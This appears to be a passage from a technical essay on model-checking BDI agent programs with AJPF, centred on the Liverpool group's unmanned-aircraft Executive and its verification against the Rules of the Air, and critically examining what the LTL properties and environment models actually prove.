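Suppose the environment class chooses at random, each time the agent asks for percepts, whether to report a collision. The check then goes like this:

1. AJPF lists the facts it needs, B(ua, collision) and A(ua, evade). For each one, it creates an object inside Java PathFinder's virtual machine that can look into the agent, and a partner outside that reads the answer.
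2. It negates the requirement. The negation is ◇(B(ua, collision) ∧ □¬A(ua, evade)): at some point the agent believes a collision is coming, and from then on "evade" is never its last action.
3. It turns the negation into a Büchi automaton, a small machine that reads an endless execution and accepts it if the machine passes through a marked state infinitely often. Two states are enough here. The automaton starts in "waiting" and may move to "unanswered", the marked state, when the agent believes in a collision and its last action was not `evade`. It can stay in "unanswered" only as long as the agent does not evade.
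4. Java PathFinder runs the interpreter with the agent program and the environment class. When the environment makes its random choice, Java PathFinder saves the state and follows one option, say "collision".
5. AJPF numbers each state it reaches, labels it with the truth of the two facts and pairs it with the states the automaton could be in.
6. If a path loops back on itself while the automaton stays in "unanswered", AJPF has found an execution that breaks the requirement, and it stops.
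7. If the path ends or reaches an old combination without a violation, Java PathFinder returns to the last choice with an untried option. When no options are left, the requirement holds.

The 2017 rules allow a violation for the toy agent. In the first cycle, the agent adopts the goal `fly` and the environment reports a collision. In the second, the agent works on its newest intention and adds the belief `collision`. In the third, it looks for a plan to deal with this belief. The only candidate has the guard `B airborne`, which fails because the agent has not yet started its plan for flying, so the agent discards the event. It then becomes airborne and performs `normal`. If the environment keeps reporting the collision, no new event occurs because the agent already believes `collision`, so the aircraft keeps flying and never evades.

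Once the checker has found this fault, the developer can add a plan for becoming airborne when there is already a collision warning, or change the environment class so that it never sends such an early warning. The second change lets the proof succeed without any change to the agent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the real sensor behaves.

Dennis and colleagues checked a version of this requirement on their toy aircraft, which took AJPF three seconds. They described the result as showing that if the agent came to believe there would be a collision, it would eventually evade. But the formula they printed is B(ua, collision) → ◇A(ua, evade), without the □ in front. Read literally, it covers only a collision belief held in the first state of the execution. The program gives the agent no such belief in that state, so the formula would be true even of an agent that never evades. The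 missing □ may be a printing error, but anyone assessing such a proof as evidence would need to see the formula that the tool checked.

The search finishes in reasonable time only if the program keeps unnecessary detail out of its states. A counter that goes up by one in every cycle would make each state look new, and Java PathFinder would never detect a loop. The AIL therefore marks such counters so that Java PathFinder ignores them when it compares states. It also groups internal steps into blocks, and Java PathFinder does not look for alternatives within a block. An environment cannot choose by drawing an ordinary random decimal number, because Dennis and colleagues estimate that a single draw would create 2⁶⁴ branches. They wrote a class that instead chooses from a short list and gives Java PathFinder one branch per entry.

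### Requirements that the language cannot express

LTL can express the order of events but not the time between them. A developer can require that the aircraft eventually evade, but not that it do so within five seconds. In their two-stage paper, Dennis and colleagues suggested that AJPF might one day produce models for UPPAAL, a checker for real-time systems, if someone first wrote an AIL interpreter for a BDI language with real-time features. A developer could have the environment send a percept when five seconds are up and require the agent to act before it arrives. That would check only the order of two events, because whoever writes the environment class decides how many reasoning cycles fit into five seconds.

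AJPF also doesn't account for probabilities, so it explores a sensor failure the same way whether it happens once in ten flights or once in a million. To calculate how likely a violation is, the group exports the program's states to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.

As in the AgentSpeak tools, the operators apply only to single facts, so a developer cannot directly express one agent's beliefs about another's. "The aircraft believes that the runway will always be clear" also has no direct translation, because LTL operators cannot appear inside B. Dennis and colleagues chose this limit in 2011 because agent languages generally do not implement full logics of belief. An agent could store a fact called `atc_believes_clear`, but the checker would not connect that name to what the other agent believes.

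The language also leaves out LTL's "next" operator. The next step of a BDI program is often unclear, as it could be the next rule or the next full cycle, and omitting the operator makes the checking algorithm simpler.

Even a requirement that fits the language can be ambiguous in English. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for checking an agent's decisions separately from the physical system it controls. The method replaces "nothing bad ever happens" with □B¬bad, where B refers to the agent's beliefs. The paper explains this formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which corresponds more closely to □¬B bad. An agent that has received no information satisfies □¬B bad, because it believes nothing, but fails □B¬bad, which requires it to believe that nothing bad is happening.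 This difference matters considerably for an aircraft whose traffic sensor has failed. Plan guards in the AIL treat lacking a belief and believing the opposite as separate conditions. In AJPF's property language, B takes only a simple fact, so a developer who wants the stronger requirement would have to give the agent a belief such as `separation_safe` and write □B(ua, separation_safe).

### Whether the checked program is the one that runs

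A common argument for AJPF is that it checks the code the agent will run. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, made this argument for robots in the nuclear industry. Their example is a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste drums, takes radiation readings and keeps its distance from the drums. A BDI agent makes the rover's decisions, and a separate component explains them to operators and inspectors. They recommended Gwendolen because AJPF could check, for instance, that the rover eventually believes it has reached its destination. They had not yet implemented the design, so the paper is evidence that researchers still recommend the tool, but not that a nuclear site uses it.

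The claim is true of the agent program, but less so of the software and hardware around it:

| Part | During the check | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | the developer's own text | the same text |
| Interpreter | built from AIL classes | the same, if the developer installs it |
| Virtual machine | Java PathFinder's | an ordinary one |
| Environment | a Java class | sensors, control systems and the physical world |

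A developer may want to install a different interpreter, because the AIL's designers optimised it for fast checking rather than fast running. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that a language's standard interpreter is often more efficient, easier to use and more up to date. They compared choosing between interpreters to choosing between C compilers, since all of them should follow the same definition of the language. But nobody has proved that the AIL interpreters follow the definitions of their languages, and in 2011 Dennis and colleagues considered such a proof beyond the scope of their work. Their GOAL interpreter implemented a variant of the published language, and they had not proved the two equivalent, although they thought settling the question would not take an insurmountable amount of work.

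Installing the AIL interpreter on the aircraft avoids much of this problem. The checker runs the interpreter along with the program, so an interpreter fault that makes the agent skip a plan in flight also makes it skip the plan during the check. The check would still miss some faults, because AJPF evaluates B with the same code the agent uses to test its guards. If that code wrongly derived from the belief base that separation was safe, the agent would act on the error and the checker would get the same wrong result.

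The aircraft's virtual machine is different from the one used for verification. Luckcuck and colleagues conceded in a footnote that Gwendolen runs as bytecode on a Java virtual machine, but maintained that AJPF exhaustively verifies the agent's source code. Both statements are correct. Java PathFinder explores what the bytecode can do if the machine executes it properly, and the proof relies on the aircraft's virtual machine, operating system and processor doing so. The proof also does not establish how long a reasoning cycle will take on that hardware.

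A fault in the checker could produce a false proof, although it would not affect the aircraft in flight. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that AJPF's LTL code had much weaker assurance than established checkers such as Spin, although they had tested it against well-known pitfalls. Errors could also come from the markings that hide counters when Java PathFinder compares states. If a developer hid a variable that affects the agent's decisions, Java PathFinder could treat a new state as an old one and skip everything that follows from it. Besides evidence about the aircraft, a certification authority may therefore want evidence about the checker, which is provided through tool qualification.

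The environment class needs the most trust, because nothing like it exists on the aircraft. Gwendolen's definition requires only that it can carry out actions, supply percepts and messages, and report whether it can still change on its own. The developer decides how it behaves. In their paper on decision-making, Dennis and colleagues therefore recommended building as few assumptions as possible into the environment. The developer works out from the program which percepts the agent can receive, and the environment class then delivers them in every possible combination. This enlarges the search, but the proof no longer depends on anyone's assumptions about how the world usually behaves.

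If the requirement then fails only because of an impossible combination, the developer can add an assumption to the formula. For the toy aircraft, it might be that no collision warning arrives before the agent believes it is airborne:

□(P(collision) → B(ua, airborne)) → □(B(ua, collision) → ◇A(ua, evade))

The part before the main arrow is the assumption. An engineer who knows the sensor can read it and object to it, which would be much harder if the assumption were written only in the environment's Java code.

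Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, used the term "reality gap" for the difference between a model of the environment and the real world, and considered the operating environment arguably the biggest challenge from outside the system. Trying every combination of percepts narrows this gap, because the proof then covers unlikely sequences as well as likely ones, but it does not ensure that the percepts are accurate. In one experiment, Dennis and colleagues gave the toy aircraft a sensor that detected only 90% of impending collisions, so the calculated probability of evading one was 90%. A requirement that begins with B(ua, collision) does not cover the other 10%, because in those cases the agent never believes a collision is coming.

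## An unmanned aircraft agent checked against the Rules of the Air

The Liverpool group's main aircraft studies concern an agent called the Executive, which makes the high-level decisions for a simulated unmanned aircraft. In 2011, Webster and colleagues checked a simple version against three Rules of the Air. By 2014, they had checked a more capable version against 23 properties.

The British rules ran to about 15,000 words. For the 2011 study, the group wanted rules that apply to an ordinary flight and mention no heights or distances, because their model contained neither. They chose these:

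- **Collision rule:** when two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right.
- **Aerodrome rule:** near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- **Clearance rule:** an aircraft must not taxi without permission.

They also wanted rules that could conflict. An aircraft that meets another head-on near an aerodrome has to turn right under the collision rule and left under the aerodrome rule.

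### Three rules in Promela

Webster and colleagues began with a version in Promela, Spin's input language, after consulting researchers at the aerospace company BAE Systems. It had four processes that exchanged messages: the Executive, a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. The Executive was a set of simple reactions, such as turning right if an aircraft approaches head-on. The sensor unit could report an approaching object, and the navigation manager could request a heading change, at any time rather than in response to modelled positions and speeds, so Spin explored the Executive's response to every order of events.

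The three rules became these formulas:

□(objectIsApproaching → direction = Right)

□((changeHeading ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise ∧ ¬objectIsApproaching) → ¬(direction = Right))

□(state = TaxiingToRunwayHoldPosition → haveATCTaxiClearance)

The translation involved some interpretation. A pilot may have to turn right near an aerodrome because of the traffic pattern, a ground signal or a controller's instruction, and the group merged these into the single fact `toldOtherwise`. They also added the condition ¬objectIsApproaching, which is not in their wording of the aerodrome rule. It gives avoiding a collision priority over that rule when the two conflict. Few pilots would object, but the formula contains the group's judgement as well as the regulator's rule.

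Spin verified each rule in milliseconds.

### The same rules in Gwendolen

The group then rewrote the Executive as a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans. They turned the sensor unit, navigation manager and air traffic control into Java code in the agent's environment, partly so they could later replace this code with a flight simulator. AJPF verified the same three rules, but each took minutes or hours.

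The collision rule now referred to the agent's beliefs:

□(B(exec, objectIsApproaching) → B(exec, direction(right)))

What this proves depends on when the agent acquires the belief `objectIsApproaching`. Webster and colleagues printed the plan that handles an approaching object, which in slightly shortened form is:

```
+!handleObjAppr : {B normalFlight, B direction(D)} <-
    -normalFlight, -direction(D), +direction(right),
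    +emergencyAvoid, +objectIsApproaching, +!pollAgents;
```

Before this plan runs, the agent receives the sensor unit's message, consults the navigation manager and decides to deal with the object. The plan sets the direction to right and then adds `objectIsApproaching`. In the printed plans, the agent therefore adds this belief while responding to the object, not when it receives the sensor's report. An agent that received the report and did nothing would never add the belief, so it would also satisfy the formula.

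Only some of the 44 plans are printed, and one of the others may add the belief earlier. If none does, the proof shows that the agent keeps its direction set to right once it has started to avoid an object, but not that it responds to every report. A formula that began with the stored sensor message, `su(objAppr)`, would also cover the response.

The formula can still catch real mistakes. To test this, Webster and colleagues planted an error of a kind that a programmer might easily make. If the agent learns at the same moment that an object is approaching and that it should change heading, it is supposed to deal with the object and leave navigation until later. They changed the plan so that the agent adopted both goals:

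`+!makeDecision(objAppr, changeHeading) : {B normalFlight} <- +!handleObjAppr, +!handleChangeHeading`

The faulty agent began to turn right and then turned left to follow its route, because it was near an aerodrome. AJPF found the error when it checked the collision rule.

In the Gwendolen version of the aerodrome rule, the exception for approaching objects has gone:

□((B(exec, changeHeading) ∧ B(exec, nearAerodrome) ∧ ¬B(exec, toldOtherwise)) → ¬B(exec, direction(right)))

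AJPF verified both this formula and the collision formula. Together they imply that the agent, when near an aerodrome and without other instructions, never believes that it is changing heading for navigation while it also believes an object is approaching. The priority that the group had written into the Promela formula now comes from the agent's plans.

The clearance rule became □(B(exec, taxiing) → B(exec, taxiClearanceGiven)). *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, an earlier account of the study by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, describes an agent with 36 plans and prints this formula with a "not" before the second belief. Taken literally, that version forbids the aircraft to taxi when it has clearance. The "not" is almost certainly a misprint, but a regulator with only the printed report could not tell which formula AJPF had checked.

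### Turning left when the other aircraft does

A pilot who always turns right in a head-on encounter will sometimes make a collision more likely. Suppose the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left. That turn would take it to the pilot's right, so the pilot would do better to turn left as well.

Webster and colleagues added plans for this to the 2011 agent. They also rewrote the sensor unit to report what the other aircraft appeared to intend. The agent turned left if the other aircraft seemed about to turn left, and turned right if the other aircraft seemed about to turn right or its intention was unknown.

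This agent breaks the original collision formula whenever it turns left, so the group replaced that formula with one for each case. The one for a right turn was:

□((B(exec, objectIsApproaching) ∧ B(exec, intention(right))) → B(exec, direction(right)))

AJPF verified all three cases, along with the aerodrome and clearance rules. Webster and colleagues regarded such a departure from the Rules of the Air as airmanship, so they saw no real conflict with the rules.

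That is reasonable, but the proof now shows only that the agent follows the group's policy for head-on encounters, not that the policy is a good one. The model doesn't represent geometry, so AJPF cannot determine whether a left turn avoids the other aircraft. If the sensor unit wrongly reports a brief wobble as the start of a left turn, and the other pilot then turns right as the rule requires, the agent will turn into the other aircraft's path even though all three formulas still hold.

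The developers changed the agent, found that it would fail the requirement, and changed the requirement. They had a good reason and explained it, but if developers can do this without anyone else's approval, a successful check provides little evidence that the agent complies with the original rule. In later work, members of the group ranked the rules so that an agent could choose which one to break.

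### A sensor that misses one aircraft in twenty

All these checks assumed that the sensor unit reported every approaching aircraft. In their earlier account, Webster and colleagues tested this assumption with the probabilistic model checker PRISM. They wrote a simple PRISM model of the aircraft, without BDI features, and first confirmed that it satisfied the three rules with a perfect sensor. Then they gave it a sensor that detected an approaching aircraft 95% of the time. They asked how likely the aircraft was to be in its emergency-avoidance state whenever an object was approaching:

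P=? [G(objectIsApproaching → state = EmergencyAvoid)]

Here G means the same as □. PRISM returned 0.867, which they reported as the aircraft turning right on only 87% of the paths where an object approached.

They did not explain why the result was lower than 95%. It was probably lower because the formula has to hold throughout a path, and one path can include several encounters. With three encounters, for example, the probability that the sensor detects every aircraft is 0.95³, or about 86%.

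Webster and colleagues thought such figures could be useful for certification because aviation requirements are often numerical. For example, a single failure that could be catastrophic must not occur more than once in a billion flying hours. The 87% is not a rate per flying hour, so it cannot be compared directly with that limit. To convert it, an engineer would need to know how often the aircraft meets another head-on and how many missed detections end in a collision.

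### The 2014 Executive and its seven subsystems

The fuller study, which Webster and colleagues published in the *Journal of Aerospace Information Systems* in May 2014, used a more detailed simulated aircraft with the registration VEC123. Its Executive takes the aircraft through eleven flight phases, from waiting at the ramp to taxying to the ramp at its destination. It communicates with seven subsystems:

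| Subsystem | What it provides |
|---|---|
| ATC | messages from air traffic control, including clearances |
| DAS, the detect-and-avoid sensor | warnings of aircraft that pose a hazard |
| Env | weather, closed airspace and changed aerodrome rules |
| Fuel | the fuel level |
| Nav | the aircraft's position |
| Planner | routes, worked out from position, destination and fuel |
| Veh | the condition of the aircraft and its flight phase |

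The Executive polls these subsystems in turn for new information. At the start of a mission, it requests the flight phase from Veh, the fuel level from Fuel, the position from Nav and permission to taxi from ATC. Once it has permission, it requests a taxi route from the Planner and passes on the position and fuel level. While it waits for one subsystem to respond, it keeps polling the others.

Webster and colleagues chose polling so that the subsystems could not overwhelm the Executive with messages. Polling also makes the state space smaller, because messages can no longer arrive in any order at any time. However, a warning from the detect-and-avoid sensor has to wait until the Executive next polls the sensor.

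### Twenty-three properties

Eight of the 23 properties come from the Rules of the Air and the other 15 from airmanship. The group based the airmanship requirements on interviews with experts and called them a representative sample, not a complete list.

| Source | Subject | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Air | avoiding collisions | 3 |
| | clearance to taxi, line up and take off | 1 |
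| | sensor alerts for the 500-foot and 1,000-foot rules | 2 |
| | weather at the destination | 1 |
| | the 500-foot rule, with distances calculated | 1 |
| Airmanship | polling each of the seven subsystems | 7 |
| | pursuing the mission, and stopping when it is complete | 2 |
| | knowing the fuel level before taxi, cruise and approach | 3 |
| | diverting around closed airspace | 2 |
| | deleting old fuel readings | 1 |

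The seven polling properties are the simplest. To express the requirement that the commander pay attention to air traffic control (ATC), Webster and colleagues wrote □◇B(exec, polled(atc)), which means that the Executive believes again and again that it has polled ATC. They considered this enough because they assumed that the ATC subsystem would pass on any news when polled. But an agent that polled ATC regularly and ignored every answer would satisfy the formula, so other properties have to cover acting on instructions.

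### Avoiding another aircraft

The collision rule now became:

□(B(exec, intruderAircraft) → ◇B(exec, flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)))

Whenever the Executive believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it is in the emergency-avoidance phase. This property has the form □(P → ◇Q), which Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) call a response pattern and describe as very common in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*.

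The rule requires a turn to the right, but the formula does not mention a direction. Webster and colleagues justified the omission by the aircraft's design, in which the Planner works out a route that steers right around the intruder once the Executive selects the phase. In 2011 the direction was one of the agent's beliefs and therefore part of the proof, but in 2014 it depended on the Planner, which AJPF did not check. If a programming error made the Planner steer left, the formula would still hold.

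The same formula also represents two other rules, one of which makes the commander responsible for taking "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, even with clearance from air traffic control. Webster and colleagues argued that changing phase was enough because this Executive could do nothing else to avoid a collision. That holds for this aircraft, but it means an agent that can do less satisfies the rule more easily. If a later version could also warn the other pilot by radio, the formula would need to change even though the rule had not.

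The other rule forbids flying so close to another aircraft as to create a danger of collision. Here the group also assumed that the sensor detects every intruder, that the Executive receives the warning, and that the Planner always chooses routes that avoid other aircraft. The rule is meant to prevent a dangerous situation, but the formula covers only the response to one. The assumption about the Planner covers most of the prevention. So although the list has three collision properties, AJPF had to prove only one thing about the Executive.

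"Eventually" also sets no deadline. An agent that changes phase after ten thousand rounds of polling still satisfies the formula, and because the model doesn't include aircraft positions, the check cannot detect a collision caused by the delay. Sogokon and colleagues describe logics in which a developer can write ◇[0,T], "within T time units". Webster and colleagues left such time limits to future work.

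The second half of the formula is a belief about the Executive's flight phase, which the Executive writes itself. *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2012) describes an intermediate version of the agent that shows why this matters. This Executive has 23 plans, and the paper prints the two for an intruder alert. When the alert starts, the agent adds the belief `flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)`, stores the previous phase and sends the autopilot a command. When the alert ends, it adds the previous phase again and sends another command, but neither plan deletes `flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)`.

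If no other plan deletes the belief that the agent is avoiding an aircraft, the agent will hold it for the rest of the flight. The 2014 formula would then be true for every later intruder, whether or not the agent responded. The 2014 paper does not print the corresponding plans, so the agent that the group checked may not have this problem. To rule it out, an assessor would have to read the agent's code or check another property, such as that the agent is never in two flight phases at once.

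A formula about actions would be harder to satisfy by accident. The group wrote one for closed airspace, along with a weaker version of the same requirement. In the weaker version, an agent that learns of a closure must eventually believe that it has put a diversion into effect. In the stronger version, it must ask the Planner for a new route, come to believe that it has one, and then send the Planner the command to use it. AJPF verified both. The collision rule has only the weaker kind of formula, although avoiding a collision is more urgent than avoiding closed airspace.

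In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster defended the general practice of checking beliefs. They pointed out that no model of the world is precise enough to predict the effect of every action. They also wanted to judge an agent roughly as people judge one another. A pilot who makes the safest choice the available information allows has behaved safely, even if that information later proves wrong. In their view, the most important thing to prove about an autonomous system is that it never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe.

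This defence works well for the belief `intruderAircraft`, which is the agent's information about the world, but less well for `flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)`. To find out whether a pilot had tried to avoid a collision, an examiner would look at how the pilot used the controls, not at an entry in the pilot's log.

### Clearance to taxi

For the clearance rule, Webster and colleagues used three formulas, since permission to taxi does not include permission to line up on the runway or take off:

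□(B(exec, taxying) → B(exec, taxiClearanceGiven))

□(B(exec, lineUp) → B(exec, lineUpClearanceGiven))

□(B(exec, takeOff) → B(exec, takeOffClearanceGiven))

The clearance formulas contain no "eventually", so the agent must already believe it has clearance in any state where it believes it is taxying. They are therefore stronger than the collision formula, because a late response violates them.

The group again stated their assumptions about the rest of the aircraft: the Planner generates only routes for which the aircraft has clearance, and the flight control system carries them out correctly, so that a plan to taxi does not end in a take-off. The check relies heavily on the assumption about the Planner, because a controller clears an aircraft to taxi along a particular route, whereas `taxiClearanceGiven` is only true or false. An Executive with permission to taxi to one runway would satisfy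 the formula even if it taxied to another.

The formula also depends on how the agent maintains the belief `taxiClearanceGiven`. If the controller withdraws permission and the agent keeps the belief, the formula remains true.

### Checking the fuel before taxi

One of the airmanship requirements is that the commander should check the current fuel level before starting to taxi. The group wrote it as:

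□(A(exec, send(planner, enactRoute, taxi, Num)) → B(exec, fuel(taxi, level, M)))

The formula, in which Num and M are variables, requires the Executive to hold some belief about the fuel level whenever it tells the Planner to put a taxi route into effect. Because the formula begins with an action, the agent cannot satisfy it merely by keeping convenient records of its flight phase.

The formal property does not require enough fuel for the flight. An Executive that believed the tank was nearly empty and taxied anyway would satisfy it. The written requirement has the same gap because it covers only checking the fuel level, but an expert who tells a pilot to check the fuel presumably expects the pilot to act on the result.

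The requirement also refers to the current fuel level. Webster and colleagues considered the formula adequate as long as the fuel sensor worked properly and did not report old levels. But a reading can also become outdated after it reaches the agent. If the Executive keeps a reading from earlier in the flight, it has a belief about fuel even if it has not checked again. The group had found a fault of roughly this kind.

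### Giving up a completed goal

The requirement that a commander need not go on trying to complete a finished mission would be odd in a pilot's handbook. Webster and colleagues thought it almost too obvious to state for a person, but not for a program, which stops pursuing a goal only if its language or its plans make it stop. They wrote:

□(B(exec, missionComplete) → ◇□(¬G(exec, completeMission) ∧ ¬I(exec, completeMission)))

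The combination ◇□ means "from some point on, always". Once the Executive believes its mission is complete, it must eventually reach a point after which it never again has the goal or the intention of completing it. With ◇ alone, an agent could satisfy the formula by dropping the goal for a moment and then taking it up again. The formula assumes one mission per run. For several missions, the group suggested either changing the requirement or treating them as parts of one mission.

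The goal is named `completeMission` in the printed formula, as in the 2012 version of the agent, but `missionComplete` in the code printed in the 2014 paper. If AJPF had searched the printed program for `completeMission`, it would never have found it, and every agent would have passed.

Another property suggests that this is only a slip in the paper. It requires the Executive to keep the goal `completeMission` until it believes the mission is complete. A program that never has a goal by that name would fail this property, but the group reported that AJPF had verified it, so the names probably matched in the files they used.

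That other property also has a drawback, because it does not let the Executive abandon a mission even if the mission has become impossible. In a pilot, this would be poor airmanship. Webster and colleagues acknowledged that it might be better to let the agent give up, but chose not to allow it in this case.

### The fuel reading that the agent forgot to delete

The group first tried out the 2014 aircraft in a flight simulator and then checked the Executive with AJPF. Most of the properties held, but some did not. One that failed was the requirement that the Executive eventually delete every belief about its fuel level:

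□(B(exec, fuel(level, L, N)) → ◇¬B(exec, fuel(level, L, N)))

L is the amount of fuel and N is the number of the message that reported it. If the Executive keeps an old reading when a new one arrives, it has two fuel levels and may use the old one. It might then approve a route that the aircraft does not have enough fuel to fly.

Webster and colleagues traced the fault as follows:

1. AJPF stopped after 5 minutes 41 seconds and 28 states and reported that the property was false.
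2. They ran the check again in a slower mode that prints the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions at each stage. In the state that caused the error, the aircraft had landed at Sumburgh airport and was back at the ramp, but the Executive still had a belief that it had 200 litres of fuel.
3. They suspected the plans for approach and landing, because the Executive last checks its fuel there. Those plans turned out to delete the reading correctly.
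4. They then went through the rest of the program. The Executive received a fuel reading at three points: when it planned its taxi at the start, its approach, and its taxi to the ramp at the end. It deleted a reading at only two of them. The missing deletion was the one at the start.
5. They added the deed `-fuel(level,F,N)` to a plan that runs after the Planner has returned a route.
6. The repaired agent passed. This check took 1 hour 58 minutes 46 seconds and covered 365 new states.

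The successful check took about 21 times as long as the failed one, because AJPF stops at the first violation. It averaged about 20 seconds per new state. In the group's earlier work on cleaning robots, Spin processed about 5,000 states a second, although the two kinds of state are not equivalent. AJPF may run the Java interpreter through a lot of the agent's reasoning between one state and the next. The successful run needed only 70 megabytes of memory.

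A repair also creates a new program, so the results for the other properties no longer strictly apply. For example, an extra deletion could easily break the requirement that the Executive know its fuel level before cruise. If each of the other 22 properties took two hours, checking them all again would take almost two days of computing time. That is slow for a programmer making frequent changes, but it would cost much less than a programme of test flights.

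The simulated flights had not revealed the bug because the aircraft always had enough fuel. An old reading matters only if the aircraft has too little fuel for what the Executive plans to do and the old reading shows enough. Webster and colleagues thought a simulation might have found the bug if the aircraft had been near Sumburgh without enough fuel to approach and land. AJPF did not need such a flight because the property concerned the agent's beliefs, not the consequences of acting on them.

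Finding this error is the best evidence in the two studies for the value of the method. Nobody had planted the error, and the group had already flown the aircraft in simulation without noticing it. But AJPF found it only because somebody had thought to require the agent to delete its fuel readings. The Rules of the Air do not mention this requirement, so properties taken only from them would probably have missed the error.

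The property also does not fully rule out the danger that prompted it. An agent could keep an old fuel reading for several minutes after receiving a new one, use the old one to approve a route, and then delete it. It would still satisfy the property, because it eventually deletes every reading. A stricter property would require that the agent never hold two different fuel levels at the same time.

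### Rules that are harder to translate

Some of the 2014 formulas are stricter than the rules they represent. Under one rule, an aircraft that cannot contact its destination by radio must not set off if the destination is in a control zone and the forecast there is bad enough. Shortened, the formula is:

□((waiting at the ramp ∧ no radio contact ∧ bad weather ∧ control zone) → □ waiting at the ramp)

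The second □ requires an aircraft that once meets these conditions to stay at the ramp forever, even if the sky clears an hour later. The rule only forbids it to leave while the conditions last. An agent that passes the check is safe in this respect, but a useful agent that leaves once the sky clears might fail.

The formula for polling the detect-and-avoid sensor has a similar problem. As printed, it requires an Executive that has been in cruise to keep polling the sensor forever, but Webster and colleagues explained that the Executive polls this sensor only in the air. Their report that the check succeeded is hard to reconcile with this, unless the printed formula differs from the one they checked or the agent keeps an old belief that it has polled the sensor.

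Other rules are hard to express in LTL. One requires an aircraft to leave the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so after landing". Requiring it to leave "eventually" is too weak, and it may be unable to leave "immediately". Webster and colleagues suggested using LTL's "next" operator, so that the agent may not delay its decision to move, or a time limit in seconds. AJPF's property language has neither a "next" operator nor time limits.

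According to Webster and colleagues, Liu formalised sixty Rules of the Air in LTL in a 2012 master's thesis at Liverpool. They took this as further evidence that LTL suits the task. The thesis does suggest that the few rules they selected were not the only ones that can be written in logic. But Liu concentrated on writing the formulas rather than verifying an aircraft, so the thesis is not evidence that an agent could satisfy all sixty rules together, or that a model checker could check them in a reasonable time.

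Sogokon and colleagues, who reviewed the 2011 study from outside the Liverpool group, were more doubtful. They thought it impractical to formalise the Rules of the Air in full, and noted that some aviation requirements refer to what a pilot of a certain skill level could do, which cannot at present be turned into formulas. They also observed that the approach depends on whether the formulas capture the intended meaning of the rules and whether the model faithfully represents the aircraft. Without a faithful model, they argued, the method cannot establish any meaningful equivalence with a pilot.

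Webster and colleagues acknowledged much of this in 2014. They wrote that one could not assume the requirements were known or the translation was accurate, and they recommended established requirements engineering methods for both. Their notes beside each property also make the assumptions unusually easy to find. For the 500-foot rule, for example, they stated that the sensor, the Planner and the flight control system must all perform adequately. In that version of the property, the Executive receives an alert called `alert500` and changes its flight phase, but never handles a distance.

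## Checking the 500-foot rule with a model of flight

If the environment model contains only alerts, AJPF can establish that the Executive responds to every alert from the sensor, but not that the aircraft stays 500 feet away from anything. The model stores no positions, so there is no distance to compare with 500 feet. Webster and colleagues called such a model explicit about messages but implicit about physical reality. It is easy to write because the developer only needs to know how the subsystems report to the agent. To check a rule that contains a distance, Webster's team needed a model in which aircraft have positions and move.

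Applying the 500-foot limit to other aircraft also took some interpretation. The British low-flying rule forbids flying within 500 feet of "any person, vessel, vehicle or structure". The rule about other aircraft forbids flying so close as to create a danger of collision, but gives no figure. Webster and colleagues assumed that a safe distance from another aircraft would be at least 500 feet and applied the limit throughout the flight, though a regulator might prefer a larger number.

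### A head-on encounter, rebuilt in Java

The encounter they modelled came from a flight simulator that the group had already built. *Certification of a Civil UAS* (Cameron, Webster and colleagues, 2011) describes a pilotless light aircraft flying roughly north between two waypoints while an intruder flies the opposite way at the same altitude. When the two are 20,000 feet apart, the Executive receives a warning and the aircraft turns right. Once the intruder has passed, the aircraft turns left to resume its route. Cameron and colleagues arbitrarily chose both the 20,000 feet and the 1,000 feet of separation they meant the manoeuvre to preserve.

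In 2012, Webster and colleagues rebuilt this encounter as a Java environment for the agent. The model had these parts:

- **The unmanned aircraft** has a latitude, longitude, heading and speed. Its altitude never changes.
- **The intruder** flies straight towards it and never alters course, whatever the unmanned aircraft does.
- **The sensor** tells the agent when the intruder comes within range and again when it has gone out of range.
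- **The manoeuvre** copies the simulated one. The group recorded the aircraft's heading before the first turn, after it and after the second turn, as well as the time between the turns.
- **The agent** is a version of the Executive with only the plans it needs for avoiding another aircraft.

The sensor was a placeholder that did not calculate whether the intruder was on a collision course. An aircraft flying safely alongside, two miles away, would also have set it off. Webster and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed out that the sensor was good enough for the one encounter they studied.

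Removing plans from the agent is a more serious limitation. The slicing method for AgentSpeak programs came with a proof that the deleted plans could not affect the result, but a developer who removes plans by hand has no such guarantee. Checking only the avoidance plans could miss a fault like the one the group planted in 2011, which arose when avoidance and navigation interacted. The smaller agent may also respond sooner than the full Executive, which polls seven subsystems in turn.

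### A belief that stands for a distance

The property is short:

□¬B(exec, separationUnsafe)

The Executive must never believe that separation is unsafe. An agent that received no information would also satisfy this requirement, so the environment class calculates the distance between the two aircraft and gives the Executive the belief `separationUnsafe` if that distance is below 500 feet.

Webster and colleagues wrote that the agent acquires the belief "only" when the distance is below 500 feet. This rules out false alarms, but the proof needs the agent to acquire the belief every time the distance falls below 500 feet. They presumably programmed both conditions, because they defined `separationUnsafe` as true exactly when the distance is below the limit. If so, the belief always reflects whether the modelled distance is below the limit, and the formula is in effect about that distance.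 On a real aircraft, the belief would be this reliable only if a sensor measured the distance correctly.

Unlike the alert version, this formula limits how long the agent can delay, because the intruder keeps approaching and a long enough delay breaks the rule. The limit depends partly on how far the aircraft move during each reasoning cycle, which whoever writes the environment decides.

### 1,001 sensor ranges

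With the sensor range fixed at 20,000 feet, the model has only one execution. Webster and colleagues acknowledged that checking it might look like ordinary testing, but argued that it offers more because AJPF checks the property at every step and reports the path to any violation. These features are useful, but a conventional test program could also log the distance at every step and stop when it fell below 500 feet.

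They then let the range vary, with one line of Java:

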